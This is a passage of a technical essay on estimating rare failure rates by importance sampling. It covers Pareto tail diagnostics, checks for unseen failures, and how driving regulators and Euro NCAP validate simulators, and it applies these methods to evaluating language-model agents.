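The Pareto tail index estimates how often weights larger than those observed would occur, based on the largest observed weights. Aki Vehtari and colleagues developed this diagnostic for importance sampling. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights, about 95 in a sample of 1,000. The distribution's shape parameter, k, is higher if large weights become rarer more slowly. The weights have finite variance if k is below 0.5 and a finite mean if k is below 1. In practice, Vehtari and colleagues treat an estimate as reliable if k is below 0.7, with a stricter limit for small samples (about 0.67 for 1,000 weights and 0.5 for 100).

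Suppose wind gusts follow a normal distribution in real use. If a proposal has the same center but only a fraction s of the spread, then k = 1 − s². That gives a k of 0.36 at 80% of the real spread and 0.75 at half the spread. The second value is above the limit because the proposal produces strong gusts far too rarely. Calculating k requires no extra runs, but there must be enough failures to fit it. With 72 failures, the fit would use only about 14 weights. The index also isn't suited to the driving example, where the weights take only three values.

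The evaluator can also estimate the rate again with a different proposal. If the estimates differ by more than random error can explain, at least one proposal probably misses something. Splitting the 1,000 driving runs equally between two similar proposals would raise the relative error of each estimate to about 21%. The evaluator could then reliably detect only differences of more than about 57%.

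Two wrong estimates can also agree. In the pendulum experiment of Corso and colleagues, if one proposal learned only falls to the left and another only falls to the right, both estimates would be about half the true rate. The evaluator can catch this by taking the failures from each proposal and calculating what their weights would have been under the other. Falls to the left would have huge weights under the proposal that learned only falls to the right. This check needs no further runs of the realistic test, but it can't find a failure that both proposals miss. Such a failure is likely if the evaluator fitted both proposals to the same cheap test, so it is better to fit them to different ones.

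The evaluator can also check how much the estimate varies across repeats. Dividing the existing runs into batches requires no new runs but measures only sampling error. Repeating everything from the cheap tests onward takes several times as many runs, but it also shows whether the fitted proposal changes between repeats. Neither method detects a consistent error like the one in the pendulum experiment. In the driving example, ten repeats of the 1,000-run experiment would have only a 4% chance of including a type A failure.

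### The cost of excluding unseen failures

None of the checks on weights can detect a kind of failure that is missing from the sample, because it has no weight to examine. In the driving example, the effective sample size is 63% of the number of observed failures. If ordinary driving fails 2 times in 10,000, the true long-run failure rate is about 0.03%.

Drawing more runs from the same proposal is an inefficient remedy because only 2% of them are ordinary drives. The evaluator would need about 750,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a type A failure, compared with about 15,000 under direct sampling. If none of those 15,000 runs produces a type A failure, the evaluator can rule out a rate of 2 in 10,000 for ordinary driving at 95% confidence. At 30 seconds each, the 15,000 runs take about five days on one machine, compared with eight hours for the original 1,000.

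Even then, unseen failures could add almost 2 in 10,000 to the estimate of 2.9. To show that they add no more than a tenth of the estimate, the evaluator would need about 102,000 direct runs without a type A failure. In general, excluding unseen failures that add more than a fraction f of the estimated rate μ takes about

$$n=\frac{3}{f\mu}$$

direct runs. A sample of that size would contain about 3/f of the failures that the evaluator already knows about. At f = 0.1 that is about 30, enough to estimate their rate by simple counting with an error of 18%. The saving from reweighting has then nearly disappeared.

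Checking an estimate takes many more answers when failures are very rare. Suppose an altered language model gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million. To rule out unseen failures as common as those already found, the evaluator would need three million answers from the original model with no new kind of failure among them. Without those answers, the reweighted estimate is still useful for measuring the known kinds of failure. To make a claim about the total rate, the evaluator needs either the direct runs or a good reason to believe that the altered model covers every kind of failure.

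Narrowing the search can make exclusion practical, as with the 150 runs in low sun, but a result with no failures then applies only to the conditions tested. Real use also supplies many ordinary cases. If 1,000 cars each met 15 comparable situations a day, they would produce 15,000 cases in one day, though any failures would happen on public roads.

### What driving rules require of a simulator

Regulators of automated driving have to decide when a manufacturer's simulations count as evidence. On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first international regulation on fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring and reporting on them in use. Their virtual testing tools must meet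 strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

According to Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, UN Regulation No. 185 depends more on safety management, a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in use than on strict test methods with pass-or-fail criteria. This explanation appears in session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* gives January 2027 as the deadline for manufacturers and describes a requirement to document how well their tests cover the intended operating conditions. Foretellix sells software for measuring such coverage.

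The UN drafted a parallel global technical regulation, which countries can adopt into their own law. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* summarizes the draft from the viewpoint of rFpro, a simulation supplier. Manufacturers would have to document numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft requires the quality of the simulation to be proportionate to the risk, but sets no minimum fidelity or accuracy threshold. A proposed amendment of June 10, 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

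The amount of evidence needed will depend partly on guidance that was still a draft in mid-2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes the guidance as an aid to interpreting both sets of rules, with a revised version due in September.

The 2022 EU text is more detailed. Manufacturers must compare the simulator with reality on chosen measures, such as positions and speeds over time, time to collision, or the moment when braking begins. They choose the required level of agreement and must justify it for the purpose of the test. They must also find out which inputs affect the results most, estimate how uncertainty in the inputs and the model affects the output, and add safety margins where needed. They record all of this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical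 tests.

These requirements would uncover many of the problems that the early checks look for, but a simulator that meets them could still predict rare failures poorly. The EU text's example measures don't include the share of known failures that the simulator reproduces. Agreement on ordinary distances and speeds, like the close match in the driving study by Luo and colleagues, is weaker evidence than that share would be.

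Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, independently checks manufacturers' predictions. Under the protocol in Euro NCAP (2025), the manufacturer predicts results across a grid of test conditions, partly from simulation, and Euro NCAP physically tests randomly chosen cells of the grid. Random selection makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the simulator to the cells that will be tested. But even if the results in ten randomly chosen cells all matched the predictions, up to about 26% of the grid's predictions could still be wrong.

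Researchers studying rare outputs of language models have mostly tested whether a statistical method recovers a known failure rate. Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two models, and Parulekar and Liu used models with one to four layers. These tests measure the accuracy of an estimated rate much more directly than the EU's comparison of simulated and real measurements. But the events are artificial, and the studies don't test whether a simulated environment matches a real one.

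OpenAI's comparisons of simulated and real failure rates are closer to the driving rules. The EU text requires manufacturers to show every year that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before approval. Manufacturers must also report safety-critical events without delay. OpenAI chose its own behaviors and graders, whereas a carmaker must give its evidence to an authority that can run its own tests.

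An evaluator of language-model agents could borrow from the EU rule and Euro NCAP. The documentation for simulated tools would list the errors and delays that only the real tools produce. An outside evaluator could then choose tasks at random and rerun them with real tools in a protected environment. If results matched on all of 30 tasks, as many as 10% of tasks could still differ, so this check alone couldn't support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000.
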